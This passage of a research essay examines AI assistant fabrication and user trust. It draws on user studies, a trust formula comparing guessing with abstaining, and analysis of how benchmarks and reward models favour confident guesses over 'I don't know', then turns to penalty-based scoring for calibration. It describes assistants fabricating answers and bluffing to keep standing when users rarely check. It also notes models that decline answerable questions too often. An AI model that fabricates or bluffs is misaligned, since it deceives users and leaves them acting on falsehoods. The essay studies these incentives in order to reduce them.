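By that standard, the best repair may restore trust in some answers and lower it in others. An assistant that tells Alice it can't look articles up, and that she should check every reference it gives her, lowers her trust in its references to about what they deserve. She may well trust it more on other subjects because it admitted a weakness. Saying only that it answers from patterns in its training data is less helpful, because that is equally true of its good answers.

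### Correcting an error before anyone complains

An assistant can also correct a fabrication that the user hasn't noticed. This should earn it more trust than an apology under pressure, because a bluffing assistant has little reason to do it. Suppose careful assistants correct their fabrications half the time and bluffing ones 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so a correction would bring the user's confidence that the assistant is careful back up from 10% to 53%, slightly above where it started. These percentages are made up, but the conclusion holds as long as careful assistants correct themselves much more often than bluffing ones do. It would fail if bluffing assistants learned to correct trivial errors for show, much as Skipper's politician professes ignorance about things that don't matter to him.

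The closest evidence comes from robots that show whether they are aware of their own failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a robot arm, taking turns to place shapes on a printed outline. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it.

Sometimes the robot then said nothing. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologized, and asked the participant to make any needed fixes. And sometimes, without waiting for a complaint, it named the mistake, apologized, and fixed anything that needed fixing.

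When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it stayed silent. The vague acknowledgement did about as well as the specific one with a repair, though the study had too few participants to rule out a modest difference. Silence also confused people. One participant said that a misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". A user who trusts an assistant's fabrication over her own correct memory makes a similar mistake.

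Acknowledging the freeze made no reliable difference. Many participants had taken it for ordinary processing time, and the researchers suggest that calling it a failure may even have made people think less of the robot. An assistant probably gains little by drawing attention to slips that nobody minds, such as a misspelled word or a clumsy sentence.

Other results also suggest an advantage to correcting first. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and others in which robots that fixed their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or didn't react. The simulated chatbot's customers also responded better when it repaired a misunderstanding without their help. But none of these experiments compared a voluntary correction with an apology that the user had to ask for, so the advantage is still mostly an inference.

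They are also easier to notice than many fabrications, which could matter a great deal. Everyone could see the triangle in the wrong place, so the robot had nothing to lose by mentioning it. An assistant that corrects an invented date may be revealing an error the user would never have discovered. The correction helps her, but it also exposes the fabrication, so the assistant may lose some trust it would have kept by staying silent.

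## How often fabrications are found out, and which behaviour costs more trust overall

An assistant that invents a date and doesn't admit it loses trust only if the user finds the error. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often users find such errors in everyday use, but a few recent studies give a rough upper limit on how often they check.

### What users say about checking

*When Should I Trust This?*, whose screenshot experiment measured how far trust falls after an exposed error, also includes a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 81% said they had noticed false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. This happened rarely for 27%, sometimes for 34%, and quite often or very often for 19%.

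About 95% of the 1,000 respondents said they verified answers at least some of the time, usually by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources, but only 14 said they always did and 39 never. They were split on the statement "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false", which scored 3.12 out of 5 on average. People who check only what seems obviously false won't catch many fabrications, because fabrications are plausible by definition. The experiment also suggests that people can't judge an answer's accuracy, though most respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could. Before participants learned the truth, they rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63.

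The 81% doesn't measure how often users check answers, because most users can know from experience that chatbots make things up and still miss nearly all of the fabrications they receive. Someone who receives ten false answers in a month, and has a 15% chance of discovering each, will notice at least one about 80% of the time. With thirty false answers, a 5% chance of discovering each gives about the same result.

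### What people do when checking is easy

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did instead of asking them about their habits. Their 199 participants answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each page showed a chatbot's answer above a button that opened a Google search. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. A browser extension logged the pages participants visited.

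On any given question, 36–38% of participants opened no other page. Most people did the same thing every time, with 82 visiting an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never doing so. There was no detectable difference in how often they looked elsewhere when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong, so they evidently weren't picking out the suspicious answers.

People who trusted chatbots were less likely to check the chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude participants already had, but they measured it after the task, when those who checked had already had several chances to find the chatbot wrong. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because checking lowered trust. If trust does discourage checking, an assistant risks less by fabricating when its users trust it more.

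More than six in ten participants opened another page on each question, but ordinary users probably check much less often. The participants had a search button under every answer, earned a small bonus for accuracy, and knew that a browser extension was logging their visits. Most people who began the survey also dropped out after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension.

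People who check a chatbot's answer may also miss the error. Participants who visited more ordinary websites weren't more accurate. They did worst on the question of when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 as correct, but many sources give 2000, which was the chatbot's wrong answer. Participants mostly looked for agreement between sources, so a single website that repeated the chatbot's mistake could have convinced them it was right.

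Users cannot check some answers online. Jones and colleagues note that people may learn only much later whether financial or dietary advice was good, that a job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice, and that some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. Users must therefore check some kinds of fabrication far more often than others. A user can look up an invented article in a minute, but she may never learn that an assistant was wrong about why her sister stopped calling.

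*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which checking an answer took one click. The 477 participants each put a question to what they believed was a new AI health assistant, and it gave them false information, in one case that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw an icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a button that checked the answer, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no such help.

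Nearly half of the people who could check the answer did so. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and seeing the warning icon alone didn't lower it. This is what one would expect if fabrications reduce trust only once someone exposes them.

Participants also found false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it used emojis and friendly phrases than when its tone was neutral, though they checked both versions about equally often. Users may therefore miss more of a friendly assistant's false answers, even if they check just as much.

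### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

People who realize that they don't know something have a reason to look further. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an AI's answer stops people from realizing this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model they used almost always got wrong.

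The table shows the share of questions on which people withheld an answer, for instance by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank. When money was at stake, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and withholding cost nothing.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Withheld an answer: no AI | Withheld an answer: AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
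| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: same, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2: same, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: same, with reminders of any payment | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3: same, with reminders of any payment | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI advice gave the right answer 27.5% of the time, and people with it 9.2%, so some participants must have given up a right answer they would have reached alone. People with AI advice were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 in the second experiment, compared with 30 for people without it. Having money at stake made people with access to AI ask for advice somewhat less often and answer more accurately, but they still withheld answers far less often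 than people who had no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set themselves a lower threshold for responding once they see a fluent answer. A simpler explanation is that participants believed the advice. Someone who is 76% sure should answer when a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so her mistake was being too confident, and her threshold needn't have changed. The researchers argue that participants couldn't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that.

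Under either explanation, a fabrication probably reduces the chance that it will be discovered, because a user who feels 76% sure has less reason to check than one who feels 30% sure. These experiments can't confirm that, since the researchers didn't record whether participants checked other sources.

### When a guess keeps more trust than an abstention

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the checking rate. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real assistant. Suppose an assistant is unsure of an answer and can either guess or abstain. Let

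- p be the chance that its guess is right,
- d the checking rate,
- g the trust it gains when the user confirms a right answer,
- f the trust it loses when she discovers a false one,
- a the trust it loses by abstaining.

Assume that an answer nobody checks leaves trust unchanged. On average, a guess then changes trust by d × [p × g − (1 − p) × f], while an abstention changes it by −a. Rearranging, a guess preserves more trust when

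p > (f − a/d) ÷ (g + f)

In the screenshot experiment, g was 0.45 and f was 1.42, in points on a five-point scale. No experiment has measured a, so the value used here, 0.3, is an assumption. If users check every answer, guessing keeps more trust than abstaining only when the guess is more than 60% likely to be right. If they check half, the threshold drops to 44%. If they check one in five, the threshold is negative, so guessing always keeps more trust, even when the answer is sure to be false. Such an answer would lose 0.28 points on average (a fifth of 1.42), just under the 0.30 lost by abstaining.

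Most fabrications are close to this extreme. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so p is nearly zero. Fabricating then costs more trust than abstaining if the checking rate is above a/f, which is 21% with these numbers. Other values of a give very different results:

| Trust lost by abstaining | Threshold if users check every answer | ...half of answers | ...one in five | ...one in twenty | Checking rate above which a sure falsehood costs more |
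|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 65% | 49% | always guess | 7% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 44% | always guess | always guess | 21% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 12% | always guess | always guess | 42% |

An estimate of 0.3 for the loss of trust from an abstention may well be too high. Users dislike abstentions, but Nahar and colleagues found that they lowered an assistant's overall rating by less than 0.1 points, if at all. But their participants had also seen many answers, whereas f comes from people who had seen a single answer and learned that it was wrong. An exposed fabrication should also reduce trust less when the assistant has a long record of other answers. The comparison depends on the ratio of a to f, and nobody has measured both in the same setting.

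Abstaining could even increase trust. In *Learning from AVA*, one user complained that general-purpose assistants tend to answer even when they aren't sure, which leaves people thinking the assistants always have the answer. If abstentions earned this user's trust, infrequent checking would favor abstaining, because she would see every abstention but confirm only some of the right answers. With a gain of 0.1 points per abstention, the threshold for guessing would be 81% if she checked every answer and 87% if she checked half. Infrequent checking therefore favors guessing only if abstentions reduce trust.

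I would not treat the numbers in any single row as precise, but the table supports a rough division. Fabricating probably loses an assistant more trust than admitting ignorance on names, dates, quotations and references, which users can check easily, but probably loses it less on claims that hardly anyone can check.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the harm done by falsehoods that users go on believing. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with laptops and jackets, wrong suggestions made people's own choices much less accurate but didn't lower their opinion of the software.

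Over repeated use, the share of users who catch a fabrication depends on how checking is spread among them. Suppose an assistant fabricates ten times for each user and 20% of answers are checked. If every user checks a random fifth of answers, 89% of them will catch at least one fabrication. If a fifth of users check everything and the rest check nothing, only 20% will. The average number of discoveries is the same, but in the second case most users never get a reason to doubt the assistant. The behavior that Yazan and colleagues recorded looks more like the second case, while the survey looks more like the first, since so few respondents said they always or never checked. Actual checking probably falls somewhere in between, with some people checking far more than others.

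The trust lost through abstentions also accumulates. If a user leaves for Google, as one AVA user threatened to, the assistant can't regain their trust, however honest it is. Another AVA user pointed out that a person who doesn't know the answer can at least say where to ask. An assistant that did this could perhaps abstain quite often without driving people away.

People should check more often, and lose more trust after an error, when more is at stake. In the survey, 39% said they double-checked because the subject was important or high-stakes. But the value of f comes partly from people who learned that a chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose of a drug they were never going to take. Someone who had taken that dose would presumably lose more than 1.42 points of trust.

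The formula also treats each user separately, although news of a fabrication can spread. When ChatGPT invented court cases for a lawyer in 2023, many people who had never asked it a legal question heard about it. Suppose each discovery reaches ten other people, and the assistant loses a tenth as much trust with each of them. The total loss then doubles, and a confident falsehood loses more trust than an admission of ignorance once the checking rate passes 11%, instead of 21%. If a scandal reached millions, fabricating could lose more trust overall even if hardly anyone checked.

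The formula leaves out any trust an assistant gains when an unchecked answer makes it look competent. If it gains even a little, the formula understates the benefit of guessing when users rarely check.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare abstentions with exposed fabrications by the same assistant. Several have some of the necessary parts:

| Experiment | Abstentions | False answers | Participants learned which answers were false |
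|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, not during the session |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in a separate group | No |
| Jones and colleagues | No | Yes | In some groups |
| *When Should I Trust This?* | No | Yes | Yes |

Papenmeier's study comes closest to a direct comparison, because the software behaved identically except on the ambiguous phrases, where it either abstained or was wrong. Participants rated its overall performance at 5.89 out of 7 when it abstained and 5.75 when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. But they never learned of the errors, so the result shows only that abstaining reduces trust about as little as undetected mistakes do.

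Somebody could easily extend the design Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin used in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. They gave 196 students a quiz of 30 difficult questions. Most of the students had a simulated chatbot, which answered 21 questions correctly and fabricated answers to the other nine, chosen at random. One fabrication credited Hearst Castle, which Julia Morgan designed, to an imaginary Italian immigrant who died penniless. After each question, students learned whether their own answer was right, so anyone who had followed a fabrication found out at once that it was wrong.

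Students kept following the chatbot anyway. Pak and colleagues report that students chose the fabricated answer on 25% of trials with a neutral chatbot and 20% with one that used polite phrases such as "with respect". If these are shares of all 30 questions, as they appear to be, students accepted about 83% of the neutral chatbot's fabrications and 67% of the polite one's. Trust averaged about 6 on a ten-point scale in both groups.

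Researchers could make the missing comparison by adding a group whose chatbot abstained on the nine questions. They could then vary the checking rate by withholding feedback on some questions, and see at what rate participants began to trust the fabricating chatbot more than the abstaining one.

### Trust received and trust deserved

All of this concerns how much trust an assistant receives, not how much it deserves, which depends on how often its answers are right and whether it admits when it has no answer. If users never check, a fabricating assistant can receive as much trust as a careful one, even though its answers are less reliable.

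Pak's study shows that people can have roughly the right amount of trust in a chatbot overall and still trust its fabrications too much. The students were right to use the chatbot, since it answered 70% of the questions correctly and students without it managed only 39%. But students with the neutral chatbot accepted its nine fabricated answers almost as often as its correct ones (83% versus 91%).

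The neutral chatbot's users also lost points on the nine questions where it fabricated. They got about one right, while students without AI would have got three or four. If the chatbot had abstained on those nine, and its users had then done as well as the students without AI, their scores would have risen from 68% to about 76%. That gain would not depend on how the abstentions affected their trust.

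The likelihood that a user will check an answer has opposite implications for the two kinds of trust. If she checks, a wrong guess wastes a little of her time and may still give her something to look up. If she doesn't, she may act on it. To serve her interests, an assistant should therefore be more reluctant to guess when she is unlikely to check, but to protect its own standing it should be less reluctant, because she is unlikely to catch the error.

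## How tests and user ratings reward guessing

How readily an assistant guesses depends largely on its training, and probably not on any estimate of how likely the user is to check. During training, developers reward some replies more than others, based mainly on tests with known answers and on people's ratings of replies. Both tend to favor a guess over "I don't know".

### Tests with no marks for abstaining

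Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a major reason models still fabricate after the later stages of training. They compare models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones.

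If a model's guess is 10% likely to be right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so even a random birthday is worth submitting. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Vague but true answers lose out too. If the test requires a date, saying that Kalai was born "sometime in autumn" is correct but earns no credit, whereas "30 September" might.

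A test that counts only correct answers can rank the worse model higher. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets three right and scores 73, even though it gave 27 false answers and the first model gave none.

In the earlier formula for when a guess keeps more trust than an abstention, this kind of grading means checking every answer (d = 1) and penalizing neither errors nor abstentions (f = a = 0). The threshold for guessing is then zero, compared with 60% for a user who checks everything under the losses assumed earlier. So checking discourages guessing only if errors are penalized.

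Kalai and colleagues found that, in mid-2025, nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a fabrication. A bluff can also earn full marks, because automated graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

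Letting a model search the web makes it guess less often, but when the search turns up nothing conclusive, the grading still favors a guess. Kalai and colleagues also don't expect much from adding more tests for hallucination, because a developer has little reason to encourage honesty if it raises a model's score on one such test but lowers it on nine better-known ones. They want the well-known tests to change, for example by deducting points for wrong answers.

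The proof shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but not how much of today's fabrication is due to benchmarks. Benchmarks influence almost every developer, but they are one pressure among several. Developers also train models to avoid falsehoods, which sometimes makes the models decline too often, as with the version of Llama that declined more than half of the questions it should have answered.

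### From ratings to rewards

Many requests have no answer key. Nobody can grade advice about a family quarrel by comparing it with a correct string of text, so developers ask people which replies they prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People see two replies to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score.
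3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard formula for the second step. For each pair, training tries to minimize

−log σ(score of the chosen reply − score of the rejected reply), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The penalty is large when the rejected reply has the higher score. If raters disagree about a kind of pair, the penalty is smallest when the gap between the two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose one reply over the other. So if raters choose a confident fabrication over an abstention nine times out of ten, the fabrication should score about 2.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of 9).

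This formula has no term for truth, so a reply's truth affects its score only if it affected the raters' choices. People are more satisfied with a fabrication than with an abstention unless someone tells them it is false. In the third step, the reward model applies the raters' preferences to many replies that no person has read.

A rater who doesn't check an answer is in the same position as a user who doesn't check it. Suppose, for illustration, that raters who look up the answer always choose "I don't know" over a fabricated answer, and that raters who don't look it up choose the fabricated answer 90% of the time.

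| Comparisons that raters check | Fabrication wins | Fabrication's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | +2.2 |
| 20% | 72% | +0.9 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.2 |
| 80% | 18% | −1.5 |

Raters would have to check about 44% of these comparisons before the reward model stopped scoring the fabrication higher.

Raters have less chance than users to discover that an answer is false. A user who acts on a false answer may later find out and trust the assistant less. By then, a rater who preferred that answer has moved on to other comparisons, and the preference is still in the training data. An assistant could therefore learn to fabricate even on subjects where its users would usually catch it.

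### Reward models mark down doubt

The best evidence that user ratings reward guessing concerns hedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that the original versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions trained on human feedback did the opposite. The researchers also had an openly available reward model score different openings for answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86.

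The people whose choices trained that reward model showed a much milder bias. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose texts that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain ones. But by the formula above, a 5.9-point gap would mean that raters almost never chose the text that expressed doubt.

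Training may have exaggerated a small preference. But the reward model's scores may not be reliable, because it was scoring stock openings such as "I think it's", which are unlike most of the texts it had learned from. If the writers of those texts hedged more when they knew less, raters may also have rejected the hedged texts for being worse answers rather than for hedging.

Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same reply, one with a low confidence score (0 to 3) and the other with a high one (7 to 10). The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the reply. When the researchers gave the better of two different replies low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the reward models scored the worse reply higher much more often than they had without the confidence scores.

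The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a widely used ranking. They took right and wrong answers to the same questions and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of them. A sensible reward model would rank the answers in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec: plain right answers first, then hedged right, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones.

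These are the results for the reward model at the top of the ranking:

| Questions | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly | Hedged right answer beats a plain wrong answer | The same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1% | 27% | 68% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 2% | 46% | 73% |
| Factual questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) | 8% | 67% | 81% |
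| Mixed tasks (BigBench) | 10% | 43% | 67% |

In school mathematics, this reward model scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged right one almost three times out of four. Across all five, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average. One reward model was an exception, but only on PlausibleQA, where it usually scored wrong answers higher when they were hedged.

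The last column shows the effect of a fairly simple fix. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it before the reward model calculated its score. This removed most of the bias without lowering average accuracy on a general test of reward models. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score the plain version higher when they could identify the right answer and the hedged version higher when they couldn't. So they already contained useful information about which answers deserved doubt, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

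Leng and colleagues propose training the reward model to favor high confidence in replies that raters chose and low confidence in replies they rejected. This improved calibration without making the assistants less accurate. The method is easier to apply because it needs no answer key, but it depends on the raters' choices. If they chose a fabrication because they didn't check it, the method would teach the reward model to favor stating it confidently.

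None of these experiments compared scores for an outright "I don't know" and a fabrication. An "I don't know" would probably score even lower than a hedged answer, because it lacks an answer as well as confidence, but that is an inference. The experiments also used openly available reward models, and the leading companies may have corrected this bias in their own.

### Votes against refusals

Pasch analyzed Chatbot Arena votes, the kind of judgement that reward models are trained on, and found that users voted heavily against refusals. Even technical refusals won less than half as often as ordinary replies, and ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary replies.

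But his technical category is much broader than abstention. It includes "I cannot access real-time legal databases" and "My knowledge only goes up to 2023". A voter may react differently to a model that can't open a database than to one that doesn't know who wrote a book. His classifier, trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies, wasn't designed to separate these cases.

We therefore can't tell from the votes how much people dislike honest admissions of ignorance specifically. But a reward model trained on them could easily learn to mark down all replies that fail to answer, for the same reason that other reward models mark down all hedges. It would then penalize honest admissions of ignorance partly because voters resented that a different model had lectured them about a joke.

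### Raters who know the answer

Raters can also judge a reply against the correct answer, as with the five-point honesty scale in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an equally wrong answer given with doubt gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. This reverses WildBench's order. If a fully right answer earns 5, a confident guess scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

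People also get better at using an AI's expressions of doubt when they learn whether its answers were right. In a game from *Relying on the Unreliable*, an AI called Marvin named the capitals of obscure countries. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing if they chose to look up the capital instead. They learned the result after each of 50 questions. When Marvin expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, players soon relied on nearly all of the certain answers and almost none of the doubtful ones. Their decisions were right 97% of the time.

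These 25 people were deciding what to rely on, not which reply they liked, and Marvin's doubt was a perfect guide. They might still have found it irritating. But losing a point by believing a confident answer gives someone a reason to value a doubtful one, and a rater who never sees the result lacks that reason.

Giving raters sources helps them less than giving them the correct answer. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which warnings and web searches helped people recognize false answers. But in Yazan and colleagues' browsing experiment, people who visited more websites weren't more accurate, partly because some websites repeated the chatbot's mistake. A rater in a hurry could be misled in the same way. Some questions, such as why a user's sister stopped calling, also have no source to check. Raters will probably keep rewarding confident guesses about these unless their instructions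 tell them not to.

### Would users leave an honest assistant?

A company might fix the tests and ratings that reward guessing and still hesitate to release the resulting assistant. In The Conversation in 2025, Wei Xing argued that users would abandon an assistant that often said it didn't know. If so, grading and ratings that favor guessing aren't really mistakes, since they push assistants toward behavior customers will tolerate.

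Nahar's study is some evidence against this. Participants strongly disliked the abstentions but rated the assistant as a whole about equally well, even when it abstained on four of 18 questions. But they were answering a questionnaire and couldn't switch to another assistant, so their ratings may not show whether they would keep using it.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied users' behavior in logs of real conversations with 15 models. Because a language model's replies vary by chance, the same model may refuse one user's request and grant a nearly identical one from another user. Kireyev compared how often users in these two groups then sent another message. He could measure the effect precisely in 13 cases, each of them one model in one set of conversations. A refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue in seven of these cases and had no clear effect in the other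 six.

The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. For GPT-4.1 mini, a later model, the estimated drop was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out a drop of one point or more. This doesn't establish that users have become more tolerant, because the estimates come from different groups of users.

Kireyev included only requests that a content filter had rated as at least slightly risky, so most of the refusals were probably about safety. If users mind admissions of ignorance less than lectures, as Pasch's votes suggest, these figures may exaggerate the effect of abstaining. Users who end a conversation in annoyance may also come back to the product later. Continuing isn't always a good sign either, because in one group refusals seemed if anything to make people continue more, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

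He also cites an earlier finding that is more favorable to Xing. Among people who gave up on a chatbot for good, about 45% had run into only one failure to make progress, and 90% had run into three or fewer. These figures leave out people who ran into the same failures and stayed. A fabrication that a user discovers could also count as such a failure, so a company can't avoid the risk just by having its chatbot always answer.

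Xing's prediction is plausible for an assistant that abstains on half of all questions, and nobody has shown that users would tolerate that rate. But an assistant needs to abstain only when it lacks a good answer. If it can answer nine questions in ten, and can tell which ones, it would abstain on 10%, less than half the highest rate that Nahar's participants saw. The commercial objection is therefore weakest for the most knowledgeable assistants, provided they don't also abstain on questions they could answer.

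The incentive to guess is stronger when a competing assistant guesses. Suppose a user asks both assistants an obscure question, and one gives a name and a date while the other apologizes for not knowing. Unless she checks the date, she has good reason to think the assistant that answered knows more. If she checks and finds the date is false, she has reason to trust the honest assistant more.

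## Training a model to say when it does not know

Ordinary grading favors guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose scoring wrong answers lower than "I don't know" and telling the model the size of the penalty. Several research groups have since used this kind of scoring as a training reward. It works well in mathematics but much less well on obscure facts, where models tend to invent names and dates.

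### Putting a price on errors

Under the proposal, the instructions for each test question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays above the threshold and abstaining pays below it.

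| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

In the earlier example of two models that each knew 70 answers out of 100, the one that guessed on the other 30 beat the one that abstained by 73 points to 70. With a threshold of 0.5, the guesser would lose by 46 to 70, and with a threshold of 0.75 it would score −8.

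Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Several Indian entrance exams do, and the American SAT and GRE used to. Hallucination researchers have used such penalties too, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold, so that one model can do best on every test by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above it. If the penalty isn't stated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model will do best on every test.

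Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. It is fairly easy to test for. A tester can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the answers become more reliable as the threshold rises, without having to decide how much confidence a phrase like "fairly sure" expresses.

### Why users' trust is the wrong basis for the penalty

Somebody still has to choose the threshold. A company might be tempted to price errors by what they cost it in users' trust, and the earlier trust formula shows where that leads. As before, d is the checking rate, g the trust gained from a confirmed right answer, f the trust lost through an exposed false one, and a the trust lost by abstaining. If we rescale these so that a right answer is worth 1 and an abstention 0, the penalty for a false answer is

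(d × f − a) ÷ (d × g + a)

With the earlier numbers (g = 0.45, f = 1.42 and an assumed a of 0.3), the company would choose these penalties:

| Checking rate | Penalty for a false answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 44% |
| 21% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | −0.71 | always |

At a checking rate of 21%, the company would set no penalty. At 5%, the penalty would be negative, so the company would give its model 0.71 points for an answer certain to be false.

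This depends on abstentions reducing trust somewhat. If they didn't reduce it at all, the checking rate would cancel out and the penalty would be about 3.2 however often users checked. A company that measures satisfaction instead of trust will find that abstentions are very unpopular, so its penalty will fall to zero at an even higher checking rate.

Setting the penalty by the harm an error does, whether or not the assistant gets caught, gives a very different result. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and would go to a pharmacist if the assistant abstained. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the penalty is 99 and the threshold is 99%. An error about a film's release date might do only a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, which makes the threshold 17%.

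Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the harm it does, but they think this is impractical for a test because harm varies with the problem, the product and its users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. That seems fine for a benchmark, which only has to measure whether a model can adjust to the stated threshold. A company whose assistant is in daily use can't set harm aside so easily, because the assistant will apply some threshold to questions about children's doses even if nobody chose one.

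Penalizing a wrong answer also requires knowing that it is wrong. Raters who don't check answers won't know this, so the training methods below use questions with known answers. This excludes questions such as why a user's sister stopped calling, for which developers can only hope that the model applies the caution it learned on checkable questions.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A threshold test records only whether the model answered. One can also ask the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and grade that estimate.

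Some ways of grading a model's stated confidence reward exaggeration. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right, and we subtract from its score the difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It loses 0.42 on average if it says 70%, but only 0.30 if it says 100%.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance:

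| Stated confidence | Loss if right (70% of the time) | Loss if wrong (30%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If c is the stated confidence and p is the real chance of being right, the average loss is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Honestly stating the real chance (c = p) makes the first term zero, but the second term stays the same whatever confidence is stated.

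But a model can change the second part by changing its answer. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, p is zero and the loss is zero. A model with nothing but the Brier score to optimize therefore has no reason to be useful. This does happen. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards:

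| Reward | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
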